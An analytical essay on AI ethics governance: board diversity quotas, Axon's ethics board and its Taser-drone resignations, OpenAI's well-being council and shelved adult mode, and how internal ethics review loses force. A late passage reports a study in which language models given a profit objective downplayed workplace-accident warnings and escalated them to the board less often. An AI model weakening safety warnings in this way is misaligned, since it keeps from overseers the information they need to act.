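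Quotas make it easier to test whether board diversity changes conduct, because they force appointments on companies that would not have made them. This gives better evidence than a correlation. In *Women Directors and E&S Performance*, Edith Ginglinger and Caroline Raskopf (2023) studied a French quota passed in 2011 and found that it improved companies' environmental and social scores. But such scores are often based on policies and committees as well as results, so a company can raise its score by setting up a committee without reducing its emissions.

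### Discussion and votes

These results are less surprising given how boards vote. The directive's annex lists how many non-executive directors a company needs to meet the 40% target and caps that number at 49% of seats.

| Non-executive seats | Seats needed for the target | Votes needed for a majority |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 8 | 3 | 5 |
| 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 15 | 6 | 8 |
| 20 | 8 | 11 |

The directors in the middle column would lose without allies even if they all voted together, and there is no reason to expect that they would. Suppose each of ten directors independently has an 80% chance of backing a profitable but harmful product. A majority of at least six will back it about 97% of the time. If the company replaces four of them with people who each have a 60% chance of backing it, a majority will still back it about 89% of the time. Although the newcomers are much more sceptical than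 their colleagues, they change about one decision in 12. They would matter more on a board that was already evenly split.

Votes against management are rare. Miriam Schwartz-Ziv and Michael Weisbach (2013), in *What Do Boards Really Do?*, read the minutes of companies partly owned by the Israeli state and found that directors disagreed with the chief executive on only 2.5% of the issues they discussed. They more often asked for further information or took an initiative. In *Gender and Board Activeness* (2017), Schwartz-Ziv found that directors were about twice as likely to do either when at least three women and three men attended. These companies are unusual, and the better-run ones may have had more balanced boards to begin with. Still, the pattern fits research showing that people in mixed groups check their assumptions more.

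A director's question can change a company's decision if the answer is awkward enough. If a director asks how a chatbot behaves with suicidal teenagers, someone may test it, and the result may persuade colleagues who would never have taken her word for it. Members of an advisory board can ask the same question, but they cannot insist on an answer as directors can.

### What AI rules ask for

The rules written specifically for AI are much less strict than Norway's quota. Article 95 of the EU's AI Act (2024), the bloc's main law on the technology, encourages companies to adopt voluntary codes of conduct. It suggests that these codes promote "inclusive and diverse development teams" and the participation of stakeholders in design. The Act is stricter with the European Commission, which Article 68 requires to ensure fair representation of the sexes and of different countries on the scientific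 panel that advises on enforcing the Act.

In the United States the main text is the *AI Risk Management Framework*, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published in 2023. It recommends that a diverse team inform decisions about AI risk, and counts demographics, disciplines, experience and expertise as kinds of diversity. It is also voluntary. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called on NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. After that, a company that had adopted the recommendation only because the government favoured it would have had little reason to keep it.

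None of these provisions requires an AI company to put anyone in particular on an ethics board, nor do the board diversity laws, which apply to directors.

### Fair access and the case against quotas

Many supporters of quotas would want them even if they had no effect on conduct. They argue that directors are powerful and well paid, and that people should have a fair chance of becoming one whatever their sex or race. According to the directive's preamble, 60% of university graduates in the EU are women, but women chaired only 8.5% of the largest listed companies in 2021. Scheele called fairness in leadership "a democracy issue" and denied that it was about competitiveness. On this view, the case for quotas doesn't depend on their effect on Tobin's Q, just as a group's right to vote doesn't depend on whether its members have improved government.

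Supporters weaken their case when they promise more than this. The preamble also cites "numerous studies" linking women in top management to profits, and predicts that women directors will help close the pay gap lower down. Bertrand and colleagues found no sign that Norway's quota had helped the much larger number of women working below board level at the affected companies. When California defended SB 826 partly on economic grounds, the judge called the research on governance and performance "inconclusive", according to Wilson Sonsini's *Court Rules Against California’s Mandated Board Diversity for Second Time*.

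The main objection in principle is that a quota treats people as members of groups. A man who has never discriminated against anyone may lose a seat because other people did. In *Crest v. Padilla* (2022), a state court ruled against AB 979. It acknowledged that legislators had spotted a real disparity, but warned that the most direct solution sometimes calls for "additional care". A federal court later held that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection and section 1981, which gives people of all races the same right to make contracts, as Akin Gump's *Assembly Bill 979, California’s Board Diversity Statute, Ruled Unconstitutional* (2023) explains. Some opponents, such as the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, regard such laws as simply racist (*California’s Unconstitutional, Morally Repugnant Racist Quotas Thrown Out by Federal Court*). Others argue that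 shareholders, as owners, should be free to elect whom they like.

Defenders reply that the existing process isn't neutral, since directors tend to recruit people they already know. The strength of this reply depends on where the unfairness occurs. If companies overlook qualified women when they fill a seat, a quota corrects the mistake directly. But if women are scarce among candidates because companies failed to promote them 20 years earlier, a quota at the top compensates a few successful women for an injustice that mostly affected others. The directive's preamble suggests that scarcity is part of the problem, since boards recruit largely from people with senior management experience, among whom women are scarcer.

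The EU's Court of Justice allows employers to favour the underrepresented sex only between equally qualified candidates, and never automatically. This compromise answers much of the objection about individual merit, but a reluctant company can still avoid appointing a woman by judging a male candidate slightly better qualified. In the United States, even milder measures are disputed. Bilyk (2026) reports in *Appeals court revives suit vs IL law pushing ‘diversity’ on nonprofit boards* that in November 2026 a federal appeals court revived a challenge to an Illinois law concerning diversity on nonprofit boards.

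An American AI company that wanted a diverse ethics board would have to consider these rulings, although none of them concerned an ethics board. Section 1981 applies to private contracts, so a company that reserved paid seats for members of particular races could face a lawsuit. It could more safely reserve seats for a patients' group, a trade union or an organisation of people whom the police have wrongly identified, and let each choose its own member. This rule would not classify anyone by race or sex, and it would ensure that the board represented different interests, which most demographic rules do not guarantee. However, German workers also chose their own representatives for reserved seats, and those representatives could vote, but the workers' wages did not rise.

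## Advisory boards at Axon and OpenAI

Unlike the worker directors in Germany, who could vote, the members of Axon's AI ethics board and OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI could only give advice. Both groups advised against something the company wanted to do. Axon held back twice and OpenAI once, but it is unclear how much of that was due to the advisers.

### How Axon's board worked

Axon makes the Taser, an electric stun weapon, and is the dominant American supplier of police body cameras. It set up its ethics board in 2018 to advise on new AI products, not to approve them. Published counts of its members differ because the board kept changing. Fortune (2018) reported eight members at the start, and the board's *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) lists 11. Three more joined in 2020, according to Biometric Update's *Axon increases AI Ethics Board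 diversity with three new members*. Some must have left by May 2022, when the board had 12 members.

This was a good board by procedural standards. Axon promised in writing to discuss ethically risky products with the members before launch and to tell them what data it had used to train its algorithms. Rick Smith, the chief executive, regularly attended meetings. The Policing Project, a nonprofit centre at New York University, drafted the agendas, and its director, Barry Friedman, later chaired the board. The members reported after the first year that Axon had never refused a request for information. At first it supplied so much that its presentations left little time for discussion. In Aghion and Tirole's model, this kind of overload leads to rubber-stamping.

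The membership was less satisfactory. Axon chose the first members itself. It invited people from civil liberties and racial justice groups, but most declined, partly because members had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. The board admitted in 2019 that it was not as diverse as it should have been.

Under that agreement, members could discuss a product once Axon had made it public, but not products still in development or those Axon had abandoned. This makes the board's record hard to judge. Members thought they had the most influence before Axon began designing a product, when changes were still easy to make. But if they talked Axon out of something at that stage, the public would probably never hear of it.

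### Face recognition on body cameras

In June 2019 the board asked Axon to commit to not developing any face-matching products, either for its cameras or for its online evidence store. According to Xconomy's *As Cities Ban Face Recognition, Body-Cam Firm Axon Also Nixes It*, Axon agreed only to keep face matching off its body cameras for the time being, and it would continue researching how to fix the problems the board had identified. Smith wrote in 2025 that Axon had continued its laboratory research ever since.

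Axon may not have given up much. In August 2018, ten months before the report, Smith said on a call that the technology was not accurate enough for operational decisions, according to Biometric Update's *Axon CEO says facial recognition not accurate enough for police body cameras*. Axon also told the board that none of its staff were working on putting face matching into a product. The market was becoming less attractive too. San Francisco had banned its public agencies from using face recognition the month before, and Somerville, Massachusetts, passed a ban on the day Axon announced its decision.

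There is some evidence on the other side. The same 2018 story mentions reports that Axon was considering real-time face recognition, and that Kairos, which supplies such software, had declined to partner with it.

The board members probably had more effect by turning the chief executive's doubts into a public promise than by stopping a product. Axon kept that promise for three and a half years after most of them had resigned, perhaps because breaking it would have been embarrassing, or perhaps because the software wasn't good enough until then.

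The board's former members also take credit for some less famous decisions. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they write that Axon withdrew a new tool for collecting social media data, promoted laws to control licence plate readers, and set up a coalition of community leaders to comment on its products. The social media tool may be a better example of constraint than face recognition because Axon already had a tool to withdraw, though outsiders don't know what it was worth to the company.

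### Tasers on drones

In 2021 Axon told the board about Project ION, a plan to mount Tasers on drones and other robots. Smith had wanted something like this for years. His 2019 book, *The End of Killing*, imagines a small drone that stops a gunman at a daycare centre within seconds. The board deliberated for about a year and in May 2022 voted 8–4 against even a narrow pilot, in which police would use the drone only where they might otherwise have fired a gun.

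The members accepted that the weapon might save lives. But according to the Policing Project (2023), which published their reasons the following January, they doubted that police forces would enforce rules on its use or punish officers who broke them. They also doubted that Axon could vet the drone operators. If a trial went ahead, they wanted a ban on autonomous weapons and a requirement that police forces get permission from legislators first.

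Axon estimated that police could have used a Taser-armed drone instead of lethal force in 57% of the fatal shootings recorded by the *Washington Post*. It did not share its analysis when The Markup asked about it for *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, and the drone might not have worked in every case where police could have used it. But even if the true figure were a tenth of Axon's estimate, more people might die if a board stopped the drone for good. The board members replied that officers may use force more often if they can fire a weapon from a distance, at figures on a screen.

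The members knew that Axon might run the pilot regardless. But on 2 June, after a gunman attacked a primary school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon unexpectedly announced that it would develop Taser drones for schools and other public places, with AI-powered surveillance to activate them. The board had never considered this use in more than a year of discussion. Axon's principles required it to consult the board before going public, and Friedman told The Markup that he had "begged" Smith to do so.

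Four days later, nine of the 12 members resigned. An Associated Press story in Sentinel Colorado reported eight resignations, but nine people signed the statement. Since only eight members had voted against the pilot, at least one of the nine had voted for it. The signatories wrote that they had joined knowing they were only advisers, and had seen Axon reject their advice before. This time, they said, Axon had skipped the consultation and embraced the constant surveillance they had warned it against for years.

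Axon announced the same day that it was pausing the project. In MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, Smith said he had meant to start a conversation about a possible solution, partly because the slow police response at Uvalde had left him "catastrophically disappointed". He thought it was unfortunate that members had left before Axon could address their technical questions. Friedman replied that there was no emergency to justify the rush, because Axon would not have produced anything for a couple of years.

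The counterfactual evidence is much better here than for face recognition. The week before, Smith had told the Associated Press that he was pressing ahead. The resignations and the wider criticism are the obvious candidates for what changed his mind within days. But Friedman's point about timing also means that the pause cost Axon little, because a company with nothing to sell for two years loses no sales by stopping for a few months.

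By January 2023, Friedman was complaining that Axon was promoting armed drones again at one of its own events. That April, Axon described robots with "less-lethal" weapons as an early concept for the longer term. In July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian manufacturer of drones and ground robots, some of which can make a noise as loud as a semiautomatic rifle to distract people. Police have many uses for unarmed drones, so Axon did not break any promise by buying the company. In September 2023, Axon told The Markup that it had no Taser drone for sale and was still exploring the idea.

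### Axon's second council and the Edmonton trial

In September 2022 Axon replaced the board with an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, made up of academics and community leaders from the United States and Britain. Axon calls the council independent, but The Markup found that an Axon executive vice president led it. A year later Axon would not let reporters interview the members, and its website had no public reports from them or copy of their operating principles. Axon has since published a year-end report for 2023. According to Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation*, the council reviews a limited number of early-stage products each year.

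The first board acknowledged that it could not examine every product either. But it set most of its own agenda, through the Policing Project, and published reports on subjects Axon had not asked about. A council led by an Axon executive is less likely to seek out problems.

Smith says that Axon started the Edmonton face recognition trial in December 2025 with "insights from" this council, but he does not mention what the council recommended. The first board had intended to discuss face recognition again once the technology improved, and in 2019 it set conditions for doing so. The software would have to be far more accurate and work equally well for every group, and evidence would have to show a real benefit. The board also said that no place should adopt face recognition without an open, democratic process.

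The trial lacked transparency. Edmonton's police commission, the civilian body that oversees the force, reviewed the plan in September 2025 and had no objection. The public heard about it on 2 December, the day the province's privacy commissioner received the police's assessment of the risks. The privacy commissioner's office said the police had no approval for the trial. The police answered that the law required them to submit an assessment but not to wait for a reply.

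However, this was only a test, in which officers received no alerts on the street and trained staff examined possible matches later. Biometric Update reports that a critical fault stopped the matching for a week, and that the police asked for three more weeks to make up for it. Police in Essex, England, had paused their use of software from the same supplier, Corsight, after an early assessment warned of possible demographic bias.

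In April 2026 the privacy commissioner was still reviewing the project, according to Taproot Edmonton's *Headlines* (2026). The chair of the police commission expected the police to report before doing anything further. Kate Robertson, a lawyer and researcher at the University of Toronto, argued that the trial had no legal basis, which the chair disputed. In a comment reproduced in Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026), Robertson called the trial probably the riskiest algorithmic surveillance programme she had seen in Canada.

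Axon has also moved closer to the live surveillance that its first board opposed. *Axon Introduces Three New AI Tools During Opening of Axon Week 2026* (2026) describes Axon Vision, which analyses live camera feeds to spot incidents as they happen. Spotting a fight is different from identifying the people in it, and the first board might have accepted detection without identification, but it was no longer there to consult.

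### OpenAI's council and adult mode

OpenAI announced its well-being council on 14 October 2025. Its eight members were researchers and clinicians who study subjects such as child development, depression and people's relationships with technology. By June 2026 the announcement, OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), listed six of them, with no explanation for the change.

OpenAI had been consulting several of the council members informally for months. They had helped it decide which parental controls to build first and how to word the message a parent receives when a teenager seems to be in distress. OpenAI welcomed this advice, so the advice did not constrain it. OpenAI had promised in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that the council would advise on product, research and policy decisions, while the company remained accountable for them.

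Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that ChatGPT would soon offer erotic content to adults. The announcement surprised his staff. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, Altman also suggested that erotica would increase growth and revenue. So at that point OpenAI wanted the product for commercial reasons.

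The council discussed the plan with OpenAI in January 2026. All eight members opposed it, as Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* also reports, citing the *Journal*. They warned that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that children would find a way to use the adult mode. One member, thinking of users who had killed themselves after becoming attached to ChatGPT, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the council that it planned to go ahead.

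OpenAI consulted the council after making the decision, a practice Rosenbacke and colleagues warn against. The council objected unequivocally, but OpenAI kept working towards a launch by the end of March.

### Why OpenAI shelved it

In early March OpenAI postponed adult mode indefinitely but said it was still coming. Later that month the *Financial Times* reported that the company had shelved it, and OpenAI confirmed that the plan was on hold with no release date (*OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot*, 2026). Reporters have identified at least five causes, and the dates help to distinguish them.

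The council's objection cannot have been enough by itself to stop the feature, because OpenAI heard it in January and continued, but it may have contributed to the company's later decision to shelve the feature. OpenAI said then that there was not yet enough evidence and that it wanted long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment. The council had told it something similar. But some of OpenAI's staff had the same worries, so the wording does not show whose argument persuaded the company.

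Staff had raised concerns about compulsive use, increasingly extreme content and the loss of real relationships. Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* reports that one senior employee left over the plan and told the *Financial Times* that AI shouldn't replace people's friends or family. Others could not see what erotica had to do with OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity. OpenAI has more reason to listen to engineers than to outside advisers, since it needs the engineers to build the product.

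The product also didn't work properly. OpenAI's system for guessing users' ages had at one point classed about 12% of minors as adults. With roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, that could have given 12 million of them access. OpenAI replied that its error rate was normal for the industry and that it was still improving the system. OpenAI had also trained its models to avoid sex, and when engineers tried to reverse this, the models produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were hard to filter out. These faults explain the delays well, but they are a weaker explanation for shelving the feature, because engineers might have fixed them in time.

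Investors had a simpler objection. Two people told the *Financial Times* that some of them thought the "relatively small upside" was not worth the damage to OpenAI's reputation. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) suggests that their objection may have been decisive. xAI's Grok had just caused a scandal by generating fake nude images of real people, including children. OpenAI was facing at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and that same week it told investors that the lawsuits were among the main risks to its business.

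Finally, OpenAI was changing its strategy to drop "side quests" and concentrate on coding assistants and other tools for work. In the same week, it shut down Sora, its video generator, and a planned $1 billion investment from Disney fell through as a result. There is no report that the council had opposed Sora. If OpenAI was prepared to close a finished product with a famous partner, it might well have dropped an unfinished and embarrassing one even without the council's advice.

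On this evidence, the council probably constrained OpenAI little, if at all. By March the company seems to have wanted adult mode far less than it had in October. The council may have contributed to this change by making the risk of further lawsuits more vivid, which would lower *g*, the gain from going ahead. OpenAI's October and March revenue forecasts for the feature would help settle this. If the forecast hardly changed, the objections must have mattered more than they appear to have.

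In September 2026, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still considering the feature, had set no date for it, and continued to restrict erotic content.

### Publicity, allies and resignation

Advisers with no vote can still make it hard for a company to ignore them. Publicity is the easiest way to do this, and they can use it repeatedly. Axon's first board published its reasons and asked Axon to reply in public, so Axon could not quietly ignore the advice. Publication also preserved the advice. Axon removed the board's reports from its website after the resignations, but they are still available through the Policing Project's *Reports of the Axon Ai Ethics Board*. When the Edmonton trial began, reporters could compare it with what the board had concluded six years earlier.

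OpenAI's council published nothing about adult mode that had a comparable effect. The public learned of the council's unanimous opposition from the *Journal* after OpenAI had postponed the launch, so the story can't have caused the postponement. It may have made it harder for OpenAI to revive the plan a few weeks later.

Allies matter because they can put pressure on a company that advisers can't, even if their motives differ. The investors who disliked adult mode were worried about OpenAI's reputation, while the psychologists were worried about lonely users and children, but both wanted the same decision. Axon's critics had an ally in the Jubitz Family Foundation, a shareholder that promotes nonviolence. It proposed that Axon stop developing Taser drones, and argued that the announcement had exposed the company to lawsuits and damaged its reputation. Axon opposed the proposal at length and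 went on exploring the weapon. Support from one charitable foundation puts much less pressure on a company than doubts among the people it expects to finance it.

Mass resignation by an advisory board works best as a threat. Suppose a project is worth $25 million to a company, and a mass resignation would cost it $30 million in lost trust. If managers expect the resignations, they will drop the project and the advisers will stay. If they misjudge the advisers and go ahead, the advisers will resign and the company will lose the $30 million. After that, cancelling the project makes sense only if it would win back more than $25 million of the lost trust. A pause might win back nearly as much and cost far less, since the company can restart the project once press coverage fades. The advisers, having already resigned, can't use the same threat against the next project.

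Axon's behaviour fits this fairly well. The company's responses also lasted for very different lengths of time:

| What the advisers opposed | When the company held back | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Face recognition on Axon's body cameras | June 2019 | Field trial after about six and a half years |
| Taser drones | June 2022 | Axon was promoting the idea again within eight months, but had none for sale in September 2023 |
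| Erotic chats in ChatGPT | March 2026 | Still no launch date in September 2026 |

The longest delay came from a published report and a promise, without any resignations, and in that case the chief executive already had doubts of his own. The resignations in 2022 were over a project he had been imagining since at least 2019, and they delayed it by a few months.

The nine members still had reason to resign. A company soon learns that it can ignore advisers who will put up with anything, and meanwhile their names help sell its products. By June 2022 Axon had broken the promise that made the board worth joining. Members would have kept their access to Axon's plans by staying, but they had just discovered that access did not guarantee that Axon would listen to them.

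The members who resigned from Axon's ethics board mostly gave up access to information. Friedman can still criticise Axon in the newspapers, as he did over Edmonton. But he now has to ask the company to publish test results that he could have requested from its engineers when he chaired the board.

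## Ethics review inside companies and the charge of ethics washing

Employees who review their own company's products have the access that Friedman lost when he left Axon's board. They can read the test results and ask an engineer to explain a strange number. But the company also pays their salaries, and critics often suspect that their real job is to make it look good. This charge is usually called ethics washing, though people use the term for several different failings.

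### Washing, decoupling and suppression

Ethics washing means using ethical language or ethics bodies to gain trust or avoid regulation without changing conduct. Accusing a company of ethics washing means accusing it of trying to mislead outsiders about how it behaves. In the 2021 journal special issue *Technology Ethics in Action*, legal scholar Elettra Bietti describes companies using ethics as an "acceptable façade" for governing themselves. Her examples include hiring philosophers who have little power over company policy, and designing apps that nudge people to spend less time on them without addressing the product's other risks.

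Decoupling, a lasting gap between an organisation's formal structures and what it does, requires no such purpose. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that organisations often adopt structures because society expects them, and gain legitimacy and resources by doing so. They wrote that these organisations then keep the structures apart from their daily work and rely on "confidence and good faith" instead of inspecting what happens. Managers may sincerely assume that the ethics committee is dealing with ethics, and never check.

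Victor Frimpong, a business researcher, introduced the term "ethics suppression" in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* for ethics review that still exists on paper but loses its influence over decisions, typically because competitors are pressing the company to move faster. The company may have meant its commitments, and its reviewers may once have had influence. They may regain it, since Frimpong expects it to rise and fall with leadership, regulation and competition.

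Suppose a company's policy requires its ethics team to review every launch. Someone with access to the company's records could look for a different sign of each failing.

| | What defines it | What the records might show |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics washing | The company means to mislead outsiders | Executives cite the ethics team when lobbying against a new law, while a memo tells product managers to ignore it |
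| Decoupling | A lasting gap between structure and practice | The company launched 40 products a year for five years, and the team reviewed about ten of them each year |
| Ethics suppression | Review loses influence under competitive pressure | The team delayed eight launches in the year before a rival's big release and one in the year after, when its time for each review fell from three weeks to three days |

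A company can be guilty of more than one of these. For example, one that suppresses its ethics reviews is also ethics washing if it keeps advertising them after learning that they have become empty. Intent is the hardest to prove because outsiders rarely see internal memos.

Public statements are a poor substitute for records. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, searched 424 articles on OpenAI's website and found some form of the word "ethics" in only 16. Words such as "safe" and "safety" appeared 687 times in 2024 alone. Wilfley and colleagues discuss these counts in connection with ethics washing, but a company that seldom uses the word "ethics" can hardly be using it to mislead people. The counts also cannot establish whether anyone at OpenAI acted on its statements about safety.

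Bietti also warns against the opposite mistake of dismissing all ethics work as a sham or as a weak alternative to law, which she calls "ethics bashing." Anyone who says that a company was wrong to fire a researcher, or that the police should not scan faces, is making a moral argument and needs moral reasoning to defend it. Also, if critics call every ethics team a sham, a company gains nothing in reputation by paying for a real one.

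Bietti concludes that most in-house ethics work is a façade, though she allows for exceptions, and she mainly objects to its limited scope. A company may let its reviewers ask whether a face recognition system is equally accurate for black and white people, but not whether the police should have it. The reviewers can then do honest, competent work and still have no say in the most important decision.

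### What people who do the work report

The broadest evidence on responsible AI work in companies comes from *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. "Responsible AI" is the industry's name for work on fairness, privacy, safety, transparency and similar concerns. All the studies gathered evidence from people who work in industry. Interviews were used in 106 of them, with an average of 27 people per study, but controlled experiments in only two. We therefore know much more about what staff believe is happening than about what causes it. Most of the studies also predate the boom in generative AI or don't cover it, and Deng and colleagues call for research inside companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

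Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had written papers that qualified for inclusion. Microsoft has its own ethics reviewers, so those five have a conflict of interest, although the review is unflattering to the industry.

It does describe progress. In the earlier studies, testing an AI system for unfairness usually depended on a few enthusiasts or began after a public embarrassment. Some developers discovered bias "by happenstance". Since 2023, researchers have more often found established procedures, specialist jobs, and teams that look for bias while still deciding what to build. One researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they thought the industry had come to take AI ethics more seriously. Some employers now count good documentation towards employees' performance targets.

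Older studies help explain why formal jobs seemed like an advance. *Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) described Silicon Valley companies starting to hire "ethics owners", people responsible for ethics across several divisions. Metcalf and colleagues concluded from their interviews that the industry's older commitments to markets, merit and technical fixes might absorb the new work. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) found that company policies, practices and outcomes were decoupled. Ethics workers had little formal authority, so they had to rely on charm and persuasion, and they took personal risks when they pushed for change. Those risks could be greatest for staff from marginalised groups, whom AI ethics is supposed to help.

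Staff in formal responsible AI jobs still lack support. According to Deng and colleagues, researchers in more than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies give responsible AI lower priority than building and releasing products. Managers with money to hire people spend it on product development. Reviewers often have to work to the product team's timetable and budget, which may leave time only for superficial tests. Senior managers frequently resist when addressing a concern would cost money or delay a launch. Some staff burn out, others move to better-funded work, and several of those who stay worry that they are just ticking boxes. Start-ups struggle even more than large companies. The same complaints appear in studies from 2024 and 2025, so companies seem to have created ethics jobs faster than they have given ethics staff any power.

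Staff in almost any department will say it needs more people, and frustrated employees may be especially willing to talk to researchers. Having many studies does not remove this bias, because most of them share it. Still, staff make a specific complaint about timetables, that the people under review set the reviewers' deadline, and a company could easily show that it did things differently.

Ethics reviewers often deal with product managers, who coordinate the engineers and designers working on a product. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 product managers and a survey of 303 people in product jobs. In earlier research, engineers and ethics specialists described product managers as the gatekeepers who decide whether to act on a concern. Product managers themselves said they only apply standards set by their superiors, and specialist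 teams handle ethics. One of them trusted that colleagues had already approved a tool as responsible. If everyone assumes that someone else has done this, a product can pass through a large company without anyone having judged whether it is responsible.

About 80% of those surveyed had taken at least one precaution, usually one that required few resources. 47% had considered or protected people's privacy, 25% had audited an AI tool, and 14% had tried adversarial testing (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave). Precautions that required more resources were more common where employers rewarded them.

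Formal policies also seemed to help, although Smith and colleagues overstate how much. They report that a policy on generative AI made adversarial testing about 14 times more likely, but it was the odds of testing that were 14 times higher. If 5% of respondents without a policy did such testing, 14 times the odds would mean just over 40% of those with one did, which is fewer than nine times as many. The policy may not have caused even this difference, because companies that write policies may have cared more to begin with. The answers were also self-reported, nearly a quarter of respondents worked in product marketing, and Google funded the research.

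Frimpong used only public documents to study four companies. He found that responsibility for ethics at Google was spread over so many departments that disputes were hard to settle. Safety researchers left OpenAI amid public arguments about the pace of its releases. Meta tended to respond to problems after a release instead of preventing them. Microsoft had formal standards and reviews before the generative AI boom, and Frimpong acknowledges that conflict there is less visible. He concludes that ethics staff at all four had more visibility than authority.

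This is plausible but hard to confirm from public documents, which seldom record what reviewers said or whether anyone listened. Frimpong worked alone and interviewed nobody. He also chose companies that faced strong competition and had already been through public controversies. To find out whether competition weakens review, he would have needed to compare them with companies under less pressure, or with the same companies in quieter years. The evidence is weakest for Microsoft, where he infers suppression mostly from the presence of pressures he expects to cause it.

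### How a review loses force

Ethics reviewers can lose an argument even when nobody decides to ignore them. Imagine a company that starts building a tool in January to rank job applicants and plans to launch it on 1 June. The engineers train it on records of past hires. The ethics team first sees the tool in mid-May and suspects that it marks women down.

In January, gathering better data would have cost $50,000. By May, it would mean retraining the tool and missing the launch, which would cost $2 million. Suppose ignoring the reviewers would cost the company $300,000 in bad publicity and lost staff (*c* in the earlier model). A company that considers only money would take their advice in January and reject it in May, even though the advice and the reviewers' powers are the same. Deng and colleagues identify review just before or after launch as a common way for ethics work to fail.

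The reviewers also lack information. The company built its tool on another company's model and cannot see how that model was trained. The applicants' records belong to the employers, who are reluctant to share them. In two weeks the reviewers manage to test 100 applications from men and 100 from women, and the tool shortlists 40 of the men and 31 of the women. If the tool treated both sexes alike, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance nearly one time in five. With 1,000 applications from each sex and the same percentages, it would almost never occur by chance.

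So the product manager has a worrying but inconclusive result and a launch date. If she waits, she will certainly miss her target, and "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff", as one product manager told Smith and colleagues. If she launches and the tool is biased, the harm falls mainly on women who will never know why they didn't get an interview.

Suppose she goes ahead with the launch despite the reviewers' objections. They may only be able to appeal to her boss, whose results depend on the same launch. Frimpong treats this inability to take a dispute higher as one of the main mechanisms of suppression. The directors might have stopped the launch, but they have never heard of the dispute.

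A determined reviewer could take her concerns to more senior people, at some risk to her career. According to Bietti, Google abruptly fired Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, in December 2020 after she wrote to colleagues about her superiors' resistance to publishing a paper she had co-written. Even if such firings are rare, other reviewers will notice them and may start to raise only the concerns they expect the company to accept.

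Software can now weaken a warning before any director reads it. In *The Profit Alignment Problem*, Eric So of MIT gave eight language models documents from a fictional maker of cleaning products. One document reported that workplace accidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, but included an official's reassurance that the total was still below the threshold for telling the board. With no stated business objective, the models recommended telling the board in 74.4% of trials. When So added a paragraph that made profitability the main objective but also warned against missing serious risks, the rate fell to 60.5%, so the board would have lost nearly one in five of the warnings.

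The models almost always identified the danger, but under the profit instruction they rated it as less severe and more often dismissed it on financial grounds. Three of the eight, including Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, hardly changed their judgments, and an instruction to put safety first did not make the models more dismissive. A company that uses software to summarise incident reports could therefore reduce the problem by choosing the model and its instructions carefully. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

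### When internal review changes a product

Companies rarely announce that their own staff talked them out of something, so the failures of internal review are easier to find than its successes. Bietti noted in 2021 that Microsoft's AI ethics board did not publish the reasons for its decisions, and that Apple had forbidden its resident philosopher to make public appearances. The shortage of public examples of success is therefore only weak evidence that reviewers achieve nothing.

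When a company publicly withdraws a product, the decision is not always due to its ethics reviewers. In June 2020 IBM announced that it would stop selling general-purpose face recognition software, and Amazon and Microsoft made similar announcements soon afterwards. Bietti attributes IBM's decision to political pressure after the killing of George Floyd in Minneapolis.

OpenAI's adult mode is a better example of internal evidence affecting a launch, because the known error rate of its age check helps explain the delays. A measured error rate is harder to dismiss than a general worry about children. It also indicated a risk of lawsuits that OpenAI itself would have to pay for, which gave the company a selfish reason to take it seriously.

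Most of the changes that practitioners describe are smaller. One product manager told Smith and colleagues about a system that requires teams to record where each dataset came from and on what terms, and to get approval for it. The approval then goes into the product's records, where security or compliance staff can check it later. In one study that Deng and colleagues reviewed, designers and product teams said a Google guidebook had helped them notice risks to customers that they had overlooked. Such changes may prevent real harm, but a company may be glad to make them.

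Support from leaders seems to matter most. In the survey by Smith and colleagues, respondents who said their leaders were committed to responsible AI were more likely to have taken every precaution on the list. One interviewee explained that when leaders set the tone, everyone else feels free to raise concerns. Smith and colleagues also cite research on German start-ups, where ethical practices became established because companies already made decisions in groups. In such companies, objecting to a product is an ordinary part of the job and therefore less risky.

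Reviewers are also more persuasive when they can tell a team how to fix its product. The product manager who complained about promotions added that if a company stops people from shipping without telling them how to proceed, the result is "a disaster". In the invented company, telling the team in January which records to use instead would have been much more useful than telling it in May not to launch.

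Reviewers who lack authority inside a company can make up for it with outside allies. Deng and colleagues report that teams put more effort into explaining their systems' decisions once customers asked for explanations. Staff also win money and attention by pointing to regulation, sometimes before it takes effect. For the hiring tool, employers who fear discrimination lawsuits would be the reviewers' natural allies. But arguments from profit work only where ethics is profitable. Deng and colleagues warn that companies may adopt only the parts of ethics that suit their business, which is little help to people who are neither customers nor likely to sue.

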